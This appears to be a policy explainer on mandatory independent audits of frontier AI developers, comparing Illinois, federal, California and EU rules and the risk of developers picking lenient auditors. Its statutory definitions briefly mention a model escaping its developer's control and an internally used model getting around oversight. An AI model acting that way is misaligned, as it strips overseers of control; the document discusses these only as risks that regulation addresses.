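# Mandatory audits of large AI developers and the problem of developers choosing friendly auditors

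## What an AI audit is and where the law requires one

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI developer by an outside party. The auditor compares the developer's claims, systems or practices with a stated standard, using material the public cannot see, such as internal test results, safety documents and interviews with staff. Company accounts have been audited in a similar way for generations, but governments have only recently begun to require audits of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Lawmakers are concerned about rare but very large harms: an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a major cyberattack without human direction, or escapes its developer's control.

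Most of these laws and bills let the developer choose and pay its auditor. This auditee-pays model gives the developer a reason to prefer a friendly auditor, meaning one less likely to find or report serious problems, and gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. How much harm this does depends on the law's other rules, including what the auditor must check and which companies must be audited. The laws differ considerably on both points, and the two that California enacted in September 2026 do not require any developer to be audited.

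### The basic terms

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. The most capable are called "frontier" models, and American lawmakers identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Computation is only a proxy for danger, but a developer can measure it and know that a model has passed the threshold before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

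The auditor examines the developer, the company that trains the model. The audit rules for frontier developers don't cover companies that only build products on someone else's model.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It might be a set of questions about handling pathogens, or a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. An audit usually draws on evaluations, but the auditor also asks who ran the test, on which version of the model, what the company had promised to do if the result was bad, and whether it kept the promise.

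A developer makes those promises in its safety framework, a document that it writes itself and that sets out its risk thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision rules. The term in American statutes is "frontier AI framework."

### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer did what the law or its own safety framework requires. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework requires. A developer can therefore pass one and fail the other.

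Suppose a developer called Larkfield promises in its framework that staff will put 200 questions about dangerous pathogens to the model before each release. If the model answers at least 70 per cent correctly, Larkfield must install a filter that refuses such requests before releasing it. Otherwise, Larkfield may release it without special safeguards. Staff run the test, the model scores 64 per cent, the head of safety signs the form, and Larkfield releases the model without a filter.

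A compliance auditor gets the test log, recomputes the score, confirms that the tested version is the one released, and finds the signature. Everything is in order, so Larkfield passes.

An adequacy assessor examines the questions and notices that nearly all of them test recall of textbook facts, whereas amateurs usually fail because their laboratory work goes wrong. She gives the model a search tool and several attempts at each question, as a real user would have, and the score rises to 81 per cent. Then she describes a stalled procedure and the model helps her fix it. She reports that the safeguards are inadequate and that Larkfield should install the filter, although the other auditor made no mistake either.

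The verdicts can also differ in the opposite direction. If Larkfield kept the filter on for every model but ran its test five weeks late and lost the form, the compliance auditor would have to report deviations from the framework, while the adequacy assessor might find very little to worry about.

If a rule requires only compliance, a developer's safest course is to promise little. A framework full of phrases such as "appropriate measures" gives the auditor almost nothing to test. An adequacy assessment prevents this, but it requires the assessor to rule on matters that experts still dispute, such as how much help to an amateur is too much, or how well a test score predicts real-world harm. A lenient assessor can judge such questions in the developer's favour far more easily than a compliance auditor can overlook a missing signature. The choice of auditor therefore matters more in an adequacy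 assessment, which could also find out more than a compliance audit.

### From disclosure to audits

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that would have required audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. On 29 September 2025 he approved a lighter law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. It also creates a channel for reporting safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and allows the state's Attorney General to seek a civil penalty (California Governor's Office, 2025). It does not require developers to bring in an auditor. New York's RAISE Act also requires disclosure but not audits.

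That left the public with documents written by the companies and no independent check on whether the companies follow them. Illinois adopted a similar disclosure scheme and added an independent check.

### Illinois

SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires audits of "large frontier developers". A developer qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, the rule covers a small laboratory inside a large conglomerate but not an independent laboratory that has spent billions on training and sold little.

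From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, such a developer must hire a third party every year to conduct an independent audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the two may not share financial interests, and the fee may not depend on the result. The audit assesses compliance with all of Section 10 of the Act, which is broader than the developer's own framework. Section 10 includes duties to write, publish and follow the framework, review it each year, publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and make no materially false statement about any of this.

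Still, this is a compliance audit. Section 10 lists ten subjects that a framework has to cover, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. An auditor can fault a framework that omits one of the ten. But the section doesn't specify how low a threshold or how strong a safeguard must be, so an auditor has no statutory ground to fail Larkfield for a bad set of questions. The audit comes closest to judging quality in a required "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, but this concerns the company's management more than its model.

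A developer that skips the audit, misstates its compliance or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered and a negligible share for the largest. If the penalty deters anyone, it will probably be because of the publicity.

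Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Act. From 1 January 2027, before the audit requirement takes effect, each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The agency will publish a list of those that have filed, which will show who is covered. A developer that fails to file risks a further penalty of $1,000 a day.

### The FRONTIER Act

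The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both kinds of audit. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors had separated the bill from a broader package, the Great American AI Act.

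The bill divides frontier developers by size. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, has had a total of more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. The 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model is the same as in Illinois.

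The two laws would therefore cover different companies. A lab that took in $60 million over three years and spent $1.5 billion on training would be a large developer under the federal bill but would fall outside the Illinois law. A company with annual revenue of $600 million that had spent only $800 million on AI in three years would need an audit under the Illinois law but not under the federal bill.

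Large developers would have to hire a third-party auditor each year, starting no later than one year after enactment or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor would check whether the developer complied with its own published framework, a narrower standard than Illinois's. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks. If those requirements were demanding, a developer could no longer pass the audit by committing to little in its framework.

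Very large developers would need both the annual compliance audit and a continuing adequacy assessment. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would carry out the assessment. In the House bill, an IVO is a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. It would examine the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, for models used internally as well as those on sale, and report at least every six months. If new information overturned an earlier finding that the safeguards were acceptable, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce a result.

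The timetable has a weak point because the duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work. If no organisation qualified, or none had staff to spare, the adequacy assessment would never start. Apparently because of this risk, the bill calls for a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own audit body, on whether enough IVOs exist and how independent they are.

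#### What counts as acceptable

Under the FRONTIER Act, mitigation is adequate when it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and magnitude of both. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

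The natural way to read the test is as a comparison of expected values. If *B* is the expected benefit of the model, *p* the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and *H* the harm it would do, the safeguards are acceptable when

*B* > *p* × *H*

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. The expected harm is $500 million a year, so a model that brings benefits of $2 billion a year passes the test. If the benefits were $50 billion a year, the model would pass at any probability below one in 100. The definition allows more danger as the model becomes more useful, with no upper limit. It also doesn't require a developer to adopt a cheap extra safeguard once the model's benefits exceed its expected harm.

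The definition also leaves open whose benefits count and how to weigh deaths against economic gains. An assessor could defend treating very large disasters as worse than their expected value suggests, because the text requires only that probability and magnitude be considered. Two competent IVOs could therefore disagree about the same evidence. The Under Secretary could make such disagreements less likely, since the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments and each licence applicant must submit its metrics and methods for approval. Until such rules exist, the chosen IVO will largely decide what "acceptable" means.

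#### Penalties, thresholds and prospects

The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, similar to the Illinois figure, but each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A developer that went a year without a required audit could owe up to $365 million. The federal Attorney General could sue, and so could state attorneys general who opt in to the scheme.

The Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. This limit is odd because the bill also directs the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Better algorithms tend to make dangerous capabilities reachable with less computation, which would be a reason to lower the 10²⁶ threshold.

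As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The November elections may have improved the odds for some measure of this kind. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees an opening for a federal standard and tougher oversight.

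### California's voluntary scheme and the other states

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors. Neither creates a duty to hire one.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to write, by 1 January 2028, the requirements and criteria for designating an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO), and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nothing in it requires a developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in the state. Sen. McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, described the result as a "voluntary flexible framework". IVO status in California therefore recognises an auditor's expertise but developers can ignore it, whereas under the federal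 bill it would license an auditor to carry out audits that the largest developers could not avoid.

Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave developers a strong incentive to volunteer. If a developer's model had a certificate from an approved body, a court hearing a lawsuit over injury or damage would have presumed that the developer had exercised reasonable care, unless the claimant rebutted that presumption (bill history in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the enacted version, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. This is a much weaker incentive, but it also gives developers less reason to shop for an easy certificate.

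The companion law regulates the auditors. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that day nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence and competence, and must disclose in each report what they could not assess. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General. CIO Dive noted that companies already seek independent testing voluntarily. In frontier safety, the registry will govern only voluntary audits for now, because SB 53 requires California developers to follow a framework but doesn't require them to be audited.

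Other states are at an earlier stage. Connecticut has a pilot, Virginia has a study, and audit provisions are pending in Massachusetts and New York.

### The European Union

The European duty is closer to an evaluation than to an audit. The EU's AI Act imposes binding obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall into this category at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure. Companies can show that they meet the obligations by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter commits to having qualified independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests.

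A signatory does not need an external evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already served as an acceptable reference for the same risk. The second is when it looked for qualified evaluators early but failed to appoint any, in which case it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions have a reasonable purpose. The exception for similar models avoids a new outside test for every minor update, and the exception for failed searches prevents a shortage of evaluators from keeping a harmless model off the market. But the developer is the first to judge whether the new model is similar enough to the old one, or whether any of the candidate evaluators was qualified. The European AI Office can challenge that decision afterwards.

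The main provisions compare as follows.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | What the outside party checks | How often | From when | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500m | Compliance with all of Section 10 | Yearly | 1 January 2028 | $1m, then $3m per later violation | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI spending in 36 months | Compliance with own framework | Yearly | Within a year of enactment | $1m per violation per day | Bill |
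| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5bn revenue and at least $10bn AI spending in 36 months | Adequacy of framework, governance and safeguards | Reports at least every 6 months | A year after first IVO with capacity is licensed | $1m per violation per day | Bill |
| California SB 813 | Auditors seeking IVO status | No audit required | IVO reports yearly to the state | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Loss of designation | Enacted |
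| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling audits of compliance with state law | No audit required | Yearly registration fee | 1 January 2029 | Removal from registry and referral | Enacted |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The model's systemic risks | With each model's risk assessment, two exceptions | August 2025 | Fines under the AI Act: 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Voluntary code |

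### What federal preemption would do

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states and localities from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three fields, one of which is third-party auditing and independent verification. The bill defines that field broadly to include outside evaluation and certification of how a developer handles catastrophic risk, and any duty to give an auditor access to a model, its weights or its training data for that purpose.

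The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws. A state could argue that a duty enacted in 2026 is not new. But the clause forbids enforcement as well as adoption, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the sponsors want it to cover. If the courts agreed with the sponsors, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement.

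For the very largest developers, the federal scheme would replace the Illinois audit duty with a more demanding one. Companies in the middle, such as the firm described earlier with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years, would go from one mandatory audit to none. There could also be a gap between the state and federal duties, because Section 9 has no delayed starting date, while the federal compliance audit can begin as late as a year after enactment. If the president signed the bill in June 2027, the Illinois duty would disappear before its first audits in January 2028, and the federal duty need not begin until June 2028.

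States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases. A state could therefore presumably refuse to buy models from a developer that had not undergone an audit. California's two new laws would probably survive largely intact, since SB 813 does not require developers to do anything and AB 1405 imposes its duties on auditors.

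Illinois lawmakers had already provided a way to avoid duplicate audits without preemption. Under SB 315, the state can designate a federal law as a substitute if it requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and if it breaks them, it also violates Illinois law. The state drops its duplicate audit but can still act if the federal one lapses or proves weaker, a power it would lose under preemption.

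Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June version of the bill, also from Obernolte and Trahan, that would have barred state laws for three years. Section 9 of the July bill sets no end date for the bar. If the federal rules on how developers choose their auditors proved too lax, Illinois could not tighten its own, and the remedy would have to come from Congress or from whatever regulations the Under Secretary had the power to issue.

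## The case for and against making audits compulsory

A case for making audits compulsory has to explain why AI developers would buy too few audits, or the wrong kind, if left to themselves. Showing that audits are useful is not enough, because companies buy many useful things without being legally required to.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but even they are cautious about a general mandate. They formally recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. They describe a duty on every developer above some threshold as a more comprehensive option, but warn that mandates "could overstep and burden innovators". Several co-authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, and some of these organisations could gain business from a mandate.

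The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that employs some of the same people, had already gone further by recommending that the law require developers of foundation models to commission outside audits of both their models and their corporate governance, before and after release. The recommendation appears in *Required Evaluations* (2024), in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a U.S. Commerce Department agency, weighed public comments on the question.

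### Safety claims that outsiders cannot check

The case for any kind of audit begins with confidentiality. Judging whether a model is safe enough to release requires some facts that only the developer has, such as how staff ran a test and which results they left out. Some of these facts should stay secret, because a published account of how a model nearly helped someone make a pathogen would help the next person who tried. The public also cannot rely on the developer's word, because the people who judge the model's safety work for a company that loses money while a release is delayed. If this is right, the public needs an outside auditor who can see the confidential material and has no stake in the launch.

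Developers often have good reason to withhold the facts that matter most, so longer public reports would not solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues expect a growing share of these facts to be confidential as developers keep some dangerous systems for internal use and publish less about how criminals misuse the others. They also point to tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. These results support outside testing, but they are weak evidence on whether it should be compulsory, because the developers had agreed to the tests.

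The obvious objection to compulsory audits is that they may leak sensitive information. When the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act appeared in June 2026, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said that its "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A leak of model weights would be the most serious, because a thief who copies them can run the model without safeguards, and the developer cannot get them back.

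Other industries manage a similar risk. Financial auditors and penetration testers (specialists whom companies pay to break into their systems) see highly sensitive material under strict contracts. An AI developer could let a few members of the audit team read certain documents on its premises and copy nothing. Some of NTIA's commenters suggested "structured transparency", in which auditors run specific queries on the data without receiving the data itself. These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. Voluntary audits carry the same risk, however, so the objection applies only to a careless mandate. It does give developers one legitimate reason to want a say in who audits them, which is to turn away firms with poor security.

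Confidentiality alone doesn't justify making audits compulsory. A developer that wanted to be believed could voluntarily hire an auditor, just as manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, to certify their products. Voluntary certification works when buyers avoid uncertified products.

### What an audit costs a volunteer

A demanding audit costs money and staff time, and may delay a launch. A developer that volunteers bears those costs while its rivals don't.

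Suppose that Larkfield, the developer from the earlier example, has one rival, Tarn. An audit costs either company $40 million. It also makes an accident that would damage the whole industry less likely, which is worth $50 million to each of them, whichever one has the audit. If only one company has an audit, the other takes $60 million of its sales during the delay. Larkfield's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, is then:

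| | Tarn has an audit | Tarn has no audit |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield has an audit | 60 | −50 |
| Larkfield has no audit | 110 | 0 |

Larkfield does $50 million better without an audit, whether or not Tarn has one. Tarn faces the same figures, so neither company has an audit and neither gains anything, although each would gain $60 million if both had audits. A law requiring both to have audits gives each company that $60 million, which neither could secure alone.

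This argument depends on customers not rewarding the audit enough. If an audit brought in more than $50 million in extra business, Larkfield would volunteer for one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks such rewards can be strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but he also accepts that competition drives a race to the bottom, and he wants legislation.

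In September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, questioned why the companies needed the government's approval to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). They don't need it, and any of them could hire a tough auditor now. But the table shows why a company might sincerely want a rule for everyone and still not act alone.

The market might supply the missing reward, but there are reasons to doubt it. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to find it easier to win government contracts and obtain insurance, but they note that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't put business customers first. Customers may also struggle to reward stricter audits, because an easy audit may produce much the same certificate as a hard one. One of NTIA's commenters thought that market incentives would probably favour lax audits, if they had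 any effect at all.

A mandate helps only if it covers a developer's competitors too. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, points out that a laboratory could spend well over $10 billion on research, earn nothing, and fall outside the bill's category of "very large" developers. He wants Congress to cover any company that passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. Foreign competitors are harder to reach, and an American developer could fairly object to a national mandate that slowed it down but not its Chinese competitors.

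The size of that disadvantage depends on the delay. Neither the Illinois audit nor the federal compliance audit has to be finished before a release, so under those laws a developer would avoid most of the $60 million in lost sales. This weakens the objection about foreign rivals, but it also weakens the argument for compulsion, because a developer might have volunteered for a cheap audit that delays nothing.

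### Bargaining over the terms

A developer that is free to decline an audit can also set conditions for accepting one. Suppose an outside group wants to see Larkfield's internal test results. The group has no right to them and probably hopes to be invited back next year, so Larkfield can offer access only to the public model and not the one its own engineers use, allow a week for the work, and keep a veto over the report. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to confidential material under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A legal duty to be audited strengthens the auditor's position because the developer can no longer refuse.

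Making audits compulsory gives auditors only limited bargaining power if developers choose and pay them. A developer cannot refuse an audit, but it can reject a particular auditor and hire another that makes fewer demands. This argument supports a mandate that also specifies what the auditor must see and may publish.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator read the unredacted version of a developer's latest risk report, get access to its most capable models, and publish a review. The evaluator would have to keep confidential details secret but could otherwise criticise the developer freely. Anthropic also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. The company deserves credit for raising this problem, since it would be choosing an evaluator itself.

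### Harm to people outside the contract

Even if audits were perfectly informative and nobody haggled over them, developers and their customers would probably buy too few, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who have no contract with either, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. If a company of that size caused a $5 trillion catastrophe, its shareholders would lose at most $1.3 trillion, and other people would bear the remaining $3.7 trillion. Suppose that a demanding audit, together with the repairs it led to, would halve the yearly chance of such a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. The expected yearly savings would be

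society: $5 trillion × 0.00005 = $250 million

shareholders: $1.3 trillion × 0.00005 = $65 million

If the audit and repairs cost $100 million a year, they would be well worth it for society but a poor investment for the company, even if the courts make the company pay every dollar it has.

Critics of audits can answer that liability law already provides a remedy for harm to third parties. Liability requires no auditors and leaves the company free to find the cheapest precaution. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Liability may well work better than an audit for accidents that a company can afford to pay for. But it offers little protection against losses larger than the company can pay,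 and victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may never be able to prove which model contributed. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the gap, though some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI.

Governments could also test the models themselves, so that developers could not choose their examiner. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough experts or adapt quickly enough, and they want to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. They prefer private auditors working under public supervision. Anthropic is more open to public examiners and suggests that a government agency could eventually supplement or replace the private ones. King would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, develop shared methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. These proposals differ on who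 should do the checking, but preferring government testing is not an objection to compulsion, because government testing would also have to be compulsory to be reliable.

### Immature standards and scarce auditors

Trade groups have argued for years that compulsory audits would come too early. In the comments NTIA collected, TechNet, which represents technology companies, called a mandate premature. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted companies to assess themselves. HRPA, commenting on AI in employment, said that mature and accepted standards for judging bias and fairness did not yet exist.

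The point about standards still holds for frontier models, even though these comments concerned AI in general and hiring software is very different from a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards. They divide audits into four levels of assurance by how much the auditor verifies independently, and think the top two are not yet feasible.

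Immature standards are a good reason not to write a fixed pass mark into law, but a weak reason to reject compliance audits. An auditor judging whether a developer's safety measures are adequate needs at least a defensible view of what a safe score is, but an auditor checking only compliance doesn't. Waiting for standards to mature also has a drawback, since auditors learn what to measure partly by doing audits.

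King praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping technical standards out of the statute, so that licensed verifiers can keep up with the technology. This flexibility makes the choice of auditor more important. Brundage and colleagues warn that loose standards encourage companies to shop for a favourable opinion, although rigid ones can turn an audit into box-ticking.

The shortage of auditors is a more immediate problem. Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", yet its proposal would require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The laws cover so few companies that a small number of auditors might be enough. But each audit could require specialists in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning, whom developers also want to hire. If a law requires more audits than competent people can carry out, unqualified people will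 probably do some of them.

King expects the bill to attract new auditors, including former engineers from AI companies and people from insurance. Brundage and colleagues propose training university researchers to help. They also warn that auditors may turn down the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits that could ruin a small firm, and suggest carefully limited legal protection for work done in good faith. A guaranteed market will probably bring in new firms, but nobody knows how quickly. The shortage is a reason to phase in a mandate, starting with the largest developers, but not to abandon it unless the supply of auditors fails to grow.

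The government also needs qualified staff. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the June draft would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

### Cost and regulatory capture

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology centre told NTIA that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". That is a serious expense for a start-up. But for the smallest company that the Illinois law covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, a $500,000 audit would cost 0.1 per cent of revenue. A thorough audit of a frontier developer would surely cost more than that, but even at 20 times the price it would cost such a company 2 per cent of revenue. An audit duty entrenches large firms if its size threshold is too low, but the thresholds in Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal all exclude ordinary start-ups.

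Large companies can also benefit by shaping the rules. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, and Sacks made this charge against a plan that Amodei published in November 2026. Amodei, who opposes a general pause in AI development, called for legislation built on five principles. One is testing and auditing, and another is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The plan also included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, and a government power to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarised Axios's report of the plan and Sacks's response.

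The charge has some merit. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Some people who want strict rules share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition among unregulated companies is dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

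Other developers' support for a mandate is hard to interpret. OpenAI had told NTIA that voluntary commitments should be enough for matters like testing before release, but on 15 September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit provisions. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A day later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as pleading for strict limits too.

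Leading companies should want a rule that binds all developers if they are trapped in a race like the one between Larkfield and Tarn, but also if they hope to keep newcomers out, so their support is weak evidence for either explanation. Self-interested support also doesn't make a law bad. For example, aviation executives championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

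Two useful questions about compulsory audits are who would write the standards and whether a newcomer could meet them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set the requirements for verifiers, so the industry could lobby over them but would not have the final say. Those requirements would matter more if they preempted state law, but the updated version of the bill that Trahan released in November 2026 has what Hashim and colleagues call a federal floor, a term that usually means states may demand more.

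### Whether the danger is large enough

Some sceptics do not think AI is dangerous enough to require mandatory audits. Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", and said that developers are responsible for making their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The Developers Alliance, a trade group, told NTIA that accountability measures "should be voluntary, and risk should be self-assessed".

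There is a reasonable argument against making audits compulsory. Developers understand their systems better than anyone else, and a serious accident would drive away customers and talented staff. Officials can't foresee where the technology is going, so their rules may require tests that no longer matter and delay products that would do a lot of good. If catastrophe is very unlikely, the public would bear these burdens every year for almost no benefit.

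The audit fee does little to support this argument. With a possible loss of $5 trillion, a $10 million audit pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of catastrophe by two in a million. Delay could cost much more. If audits held back useful products worth $1 billion a year, they would have to reduce the yearly chance by one in 5,000 to justify that cost. Even a perfect audit could not do that in the earlier example, where the risk was only one in 10,000.

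This objection applies to any mandate, and better drafting can only partly address it. A law that lets developers release models during the audit avoids most of the delay, but the audit can then no longer stop a dangerous release. A sceptic can also accept that a catastrophe is possible and still oppose a mandate, because they doubt that audits would make one less likely.

### False confidence

An audit could increase the danger if a clean report led people to trust a developer more than the auditor's work justified. The public thinks that a financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise less than that, and accountants call the difference the "expectations gap." According to Brundage and colleagues, the gap has persisted even after major reforms.

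An AI audit could create the same false confidence. Larkfield passed its compliance audit even though its model could help an amateur with a stalled laboratory procedure. A hospital or government department that heard only that Larkfield had passed might skip precautions it would otherwise take. Compulsory audits could make this worse, because people may assume that the state vouches for an audit it requires.

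Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level of assurance and what the auditor did not examine. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, and they can rule out significant deception only at the highest. These labels would help insurers and regulators, but most people will hear only that the company passed.

The risk of giving the public false confidence counts somewhat against any audit mandate, and it grows with the leniency of the auditor. A demanding auditor will find some problems even if the public reads too much into the result. But if developers can count on a clean report from a friendly auditor, the mandate reassures the public without improving safety, and could leave people worse off than with no mandate.

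## How letting developers choose their auditor biases the result

A developer can get a friendly report by hiring a lenient or less skilled auditor, or by consulting several auditors and publishing only the most favorable opinion. Both methods work even if every auditor in the market is honest. A developer can also influence the auditor it already has, because that auditor may want next year's contract, need access to the next model, or sell the developer other services.

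Lawmakers often try to prevent corruption. Illinois, for example, bans shared financial interests between developer and auditor. But under such a ban, the developer can still choose whichever honest auditor suits it best.

### Hiring a lenient or less skilled auditor

Honest experts disagree about how hard to test a model before calling it safe. Larkfield's model looked safe until an assessor gave it a search tool and several attempts at each question. Suppose another assessor believes that a test without tools is good enough. Larkfield can learn this from her published work and hire her for that reason. She will report her results honestly, but her test will find the model safe, so Larkfield will never install the filter.

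A developer might end up with a lenient auditor even if it wasn't looking for one. Thorough testing costs more and takes longer, so a developer that accepts the lowest bid will tend to get a weaker audit.

A hypothetical example shows how much the auditor's skill matters. Of 100 developers, 20 have a serious flaw in their safeguards, and no auditor ever raises a false alarm.

| | Strong auditor (catches 80% of flaws) | Weak auditor (catches 30% of flaws) |
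|---|---|---|
| Flawed developers caught | 16 | 6 |
| Flawed developers with a clean report | 4 | 14 |
| Sound developers with a clean report | 80 | 80 |
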